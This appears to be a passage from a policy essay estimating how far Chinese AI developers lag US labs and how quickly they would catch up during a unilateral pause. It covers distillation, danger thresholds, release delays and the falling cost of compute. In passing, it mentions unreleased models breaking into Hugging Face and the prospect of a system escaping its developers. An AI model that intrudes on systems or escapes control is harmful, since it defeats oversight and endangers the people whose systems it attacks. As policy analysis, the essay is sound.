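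| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comes out four, six or seven months behind depending on the test. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill. In one of the longer tests, a model has to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did worse on this test, but AISI can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack the hacking skill or because they can't follow a long plan. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Someone who worries about loss of control would want to know how well a follower's models can do AI research, and a hacking test doesn't measure that.

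The measurements also differ on whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. CAISI reports a widening gap, but The Decoder points to an independent index on which it has stayed about the same. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed" and notes that Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But a follower may need months to make up even a small difference in score.

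Developers' own claims are even less help. Moonshot presents its Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that the benchmark results, taken at face value, put K3 level with models released one to seven weeks earlier, but rejects that reading. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the joint British and American test put K3 about six months behind on cyber.

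Even a single index can yield different estimates of the lag. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, above GPT-5 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). GPT-5 was then eight and a half months old and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old, so the lag was between five and eight and a half months, before allowing for errors of several points in each score.

Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies sometimes hold their best models back for months. ChinaTalk's article on what an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI therefore adds two months to the American lead. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, but it is probably right to lengthen the lead, since there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out.

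### How much followers owe to the leader

The Institute for Progress has estimated how far behind China would be without distillation, which here means training on American models' answers. According to ChinaTalk, the institute puts the computing power of the top American laboratories at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, including chips the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months.

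A factor of sixteen in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lead is 3.25 months per doubling. Distillation's 6.5 months are therefore equivalent to two doublings. This agrees with a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, which compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 16 times as much computing power. At the same rate, Parrack's figure of nine times would give a lead of about 10 months. The AI Futures Project once used a figure of five times, which would give about seven and a half months. That is close to the actual lag of about seven months, so copying would explain almost nothing. The project expected a lead of only three to six months from that advantage, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses.

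Besides subtracting the actual lag from the expected one, the institute used experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it. But it relies partly on the same experiments, so the two estimates aren't independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

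In the R1 experiments, distillation cut the computing power needed several-fold on a science test and by a factor of hundreds or more on a maths test. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged" for this reason. An average lag of six months could therefore be badly wrong for the capability that matters most. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have copied most in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software by itself, and are closest to the frontier there. A model that is good at this can help to build its own successor or write tools for breaking into other people's systems, so the lag may be shortest for the most dangerous capability.

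Followers also gain from more than distillation. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind someone to face less wind. A company a few months behind can buy the same training data and practice environments after their price has fallen, and can skip experiments the leader has already done. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the whole benefit is somewhat more than 6.5 months, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could no longer follow so closely.

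These figures may soon be out of date. Anthropic reported in 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI hired testers to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or most of the commands it runs, so coding ability remains relatively easy to copy.

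### From a lag to a catch-up time

"Catching up" can refer to the time a follower needs to reach the frozen frontier, how fast it advances once it has nobody left to copy, or the date it crosses the danger threshold. Knowing that a follower is seven months behind is not enough to determine any of these.

The Institute for Progress's figures can give a rough catch-up time. Suppose that without copying, China would be 13 months behind and would move as fast as the United States does now. If the United States stopped, China's own work would close that distance at a rate of one month per month. Now suppose that copying always recovers half of the distance that is left. After *t* months, the remaining gap is

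(13 − *t*)/2.

The gap starts at 6.5 months, which matches the present lag, and reaches zero in month 13. Until then, the follower advances at half speed because it has less left to copy each month.

If China instead permanently kept everything it had gained from copying, the gap would be 6.5 − *t* and China would catch up in six and a half months. The true figure is probably between these two cases. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, which Gan uses, is near the upper end.

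Under the first assumption, stopping distillation would double the American lead but would not change the catch-up time, because China would start 13 months behind instead of six and a half but close the gap at full speed instead of half speed. This would help a country that wants to stay ahead a lot, but it would not help someone who wants the longest possible pause, because the pause already leaves the follower with less and less to copy. If copied progress is permanent, however, stopping distillation early would also lengthen the pause.

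The follower's speed after it catches up is much less certain. The calculation above assumes that China would continue at America's old speed. In Gan's model, a follower working alone at the same level of capability moves at 13 percent of the leader's speed. The calculation and the model both start with a lag of about six months and a catch-up time of about a year, so a better measurement of the lag wouldn't show which is right.

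Followers may slow down as they catch up with the leader. Epoch's newsletter points out that repeating the leader's discoveries and training on its models' answers mainly help a company to draw level. To overtake the leader, the company has to make new discoveries faster, and Epoch sees no reason to expect that from companies with fewer chips. Hindustan Times reports a comparison of followers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it. If this is right, the United States could slow down frontier AI everywhere by slowing down alone. In *America First*, mtslive describes this as "No treaty required" but admits that the idea has little evidence behind it.

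Chinese developers can also make advances of their own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times, although many work in the United States, and DeepSeek has invented methods that American companies now use. Chinese companies have had little reason to use scarce chips to explore the frontier while others were doing it, and they might change how they work if the leader stopped. The fact that they now follow the leader is therefore weak evidence about how fast they would advance alone.

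### Where the danger threshold lies

The table assumes that the threshold is beyond the frozen frontier and the leader stays paused. It shows the month in which the follower crosses the threshold, depending on how fast it catches up and how fast it advances afterwards. Distances beyond the frontier are in months of progress at the leader's pre-pause speed.

| Catch-up time | Speed after catching up | Threshold 3 months beyond the frontier | Threshold 12 months beyond |
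|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | Full | Month 9.5 | Month 18.5 |
| 6.5 months | Half | Month 12.5 | Month 30.5 |
| 13 months | Full | Month 16 | Month 25 |
| 13 months | Half | Month 19 | Month 37 |

Doubling the catch-up time delays the follower by six and a half months wherever the threshold is. Halving its later speed delays it by three months if the threshold is close and by twelve if it is far. So people who think the danger is a year or more away should care more about how well Chinese developers can work alone than about the commonly quoted lag.

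If the threshold is below the frozen frontier, the leader has already built a system that could do catastrophic harm, and the follower will build one before it catches up. This case is most plausible when the harm comes from misuse. An American company may be able to screen the users of a dangerous model, but once a Chinese company releases the weights of an equally capable one, nobody can recall the copies.

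A pause can still help in this case. Suppose the threshold is two months below today's frontier. If the United States carries on, a follower that stays six and a half months behind will cross it in four and a half months. If the United States pauses and copying recovers half of the remaining distance, as above, the follower will need nine months, giving defenders twice as long to repair vulnerable software. If copied progress is permanent, though, the follower will still need only four and a half months after a pause.

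If the threshold for loss of control were below the frontier, the leader would have paused too late. It would have to stop both training new models and using its best one, and the follower's catch-up time would only measure the time until a second such system appeared.

### One estimate, three readings

People who agree on the catch-up time can still draw different conclusions from it.

| View | If the follower needs about 6 months | If the follower needs about 13 months |
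|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead | Don't pause alone, since even three months would use up about half of the advantage | A short pause does less damage, but a larger lead would still be better |
| Spend the lead on safety | Pause for up to 6 months, less a margin for error | Pause for up to 13 months, about the extra year that Amodei hopes for |
| Delay the first dangerous system | A pause alone buys little, so the holdout has to join almost at once | A pause alone buys about a year, which leaves more time to bring the holdout in |

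The last row assumes that the threshold is beyond the frontier and that the follower then moves at full speed. If it moves more slowly, the pause gains more time than the catch-up time alone suggests.

People who want to keep the lead have a clear argument if the catch-up time is short, but Qian objects that if it is long, they need to say how long would be enough. People who would use the lead for a pause need the most accurate figure, because they plan to use nearly all of it. A government that paused for 12 months, expecting China to need 13, would end up five and a half months behind if China needed only six and a half. Someone who cares only about the first dangerous system wouldn't mind losing the lead, but that system would arrive six and a half months earlier than expected, leaving too little time to negotiate.

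A cautious government would probably plan around a figure close to the lag, which has at least been measured, and treat any extra time as a bonus. Planning this way makes a unilateral pause look less attractive than ChinaTalk suggests, but it avoids relying on an estimate of copying that could be off by several times.

### Restricting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk examines two policies milder than a full stop. One would restrict what companies put into AI research, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate the research. The other would let companies keep building but make them wait longer before releasing new models, so that they could test them. ChinaTalk expects the restrictions to erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it, and the delays to preserve the lead or even widen it.

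It argues that companies restricted to fewer chips lose proportionally less progress, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. By the Institute for Progress's figures, if American companies gave up half of their computing power, their advantage would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold and they would lose 3.25 months of progress. If copying still recovered half of the difference, the lead over China would shrink from six and a half months to about five. So the slowdown would delay the first dangerous system by 3.25 months and shorten the lead by half as much. In the example of month 12 and month 18, each month of delay shortened the lead by a full month.

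This is a better trade-off, but the companies would make an enormous sacrifice, giving up half of all their chips, for a delay of only about three months. A permanent cap would cause a longer delay, because American companies would otherwise have kept adding chips. But Chinese companies would keep adding theirs, and the lead would shrink each time they doubled their stock.

ChinaTalk supposes that distillation and similar methods save China about six months. If American companies kept developing models but held each one for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer for new models to learn from, so the order of the best public models might not change much. The gap between what American and Chinese companies had built could even grow.

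People who want to keep the lead should therefore like this policy, and so should people who worry mainly about misuse, since attackers would also have to wait. But it would not delay the first system that could escape its developers. ChinaTalk accepts that the policy isn't pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before. The Institute for Progress notes that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased. A longer wait before release would not have prevented that break-in. The policy would help with loss of control only if the companies used the wait to find faults they would otherwise have missed, and stopped when they found one.

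### When a fixed capability gets cheaper

So far the follower has been China, but as the computing power needed for a given capability falls, developers with far fewer chips can reach it too. This matters most to people who judge a pause by absolute capability. Suppose a small country can now build what the leader built three years ago. On the absolute view, this is a threat if that system was dangerous, even though the country would pose no threat if only rank counted.

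Nobody knows how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. The older estimate, which the MIRI draft agreement uses, is a factor of about three each year. It comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that give three to four, including a guess by Amodei. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of between 16 and 60, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including the later stages of training.

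For each of several capability levels, the researcher picked out the models that reached it with less computing power than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the computing power needed to reach that level is falling. The median line shows it falling by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusts more gives a factor of 60. The researcher's own forecast for the following year was lower than the title suggests, at about 20, with an 80 percent chance of being between 2 and 200.

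A newsletter from Epoch AI criticises this way of drawing lines because each line rests on a few models and the method has sometimes produced absurd results, such as a factor of 30,000 a year. Companies may also tune newer models to do well on tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. The newsletter's author also has doubts about the alternative, since a critic has argued that his own earlier statistical estimate could be up to nine times too fast. His best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent chance of being between 2 and 50, so the two forecasts overlap almost completely.

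The difference still matters a lot for a treaty. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, roughly the scale of the largest American models of 2025. The table shows what would happen if the compute needed to train it fell steadily for two years. The last column uses the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep undeclared, the equivalent of 16 H100 chips.

| Yearly fall in cost | Computation needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s |
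|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 3 weeks |

With a factor of three, developing the capability would still require a large data centre, but with a factor of 60, a small company could train a model with that capability in secret within a month.

The higher rates might not continue during a pause. Epoch's newsletter argues that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including the answers of stronger models. If the frontier stopped moving, small developers could still learn from existing models, so building anything below the frontier would probably keep getting cheaper. But they would have no stronger model to learn from when trying to go beyond it. Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. In one experiment the newsletter describes,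 a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A holdout with few chips may therefore gain less than the average figures suggest.

Even so, as dangerous systems come to need less computing power, each new member adds less time to a pause. Suppose one holdout has a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous system needs today, another has a hundredth, and neither buys more chips. If the first joins the pause, the world gains the time between when the first could have built the system and when the second can. That is 25 months if the computing power needed falls by a factor of three a year, a year if it falls by a factor of ten, and less than seven months if it falls by a factor of 60. Members would need to persuade the second holdout to join before that time runs out.
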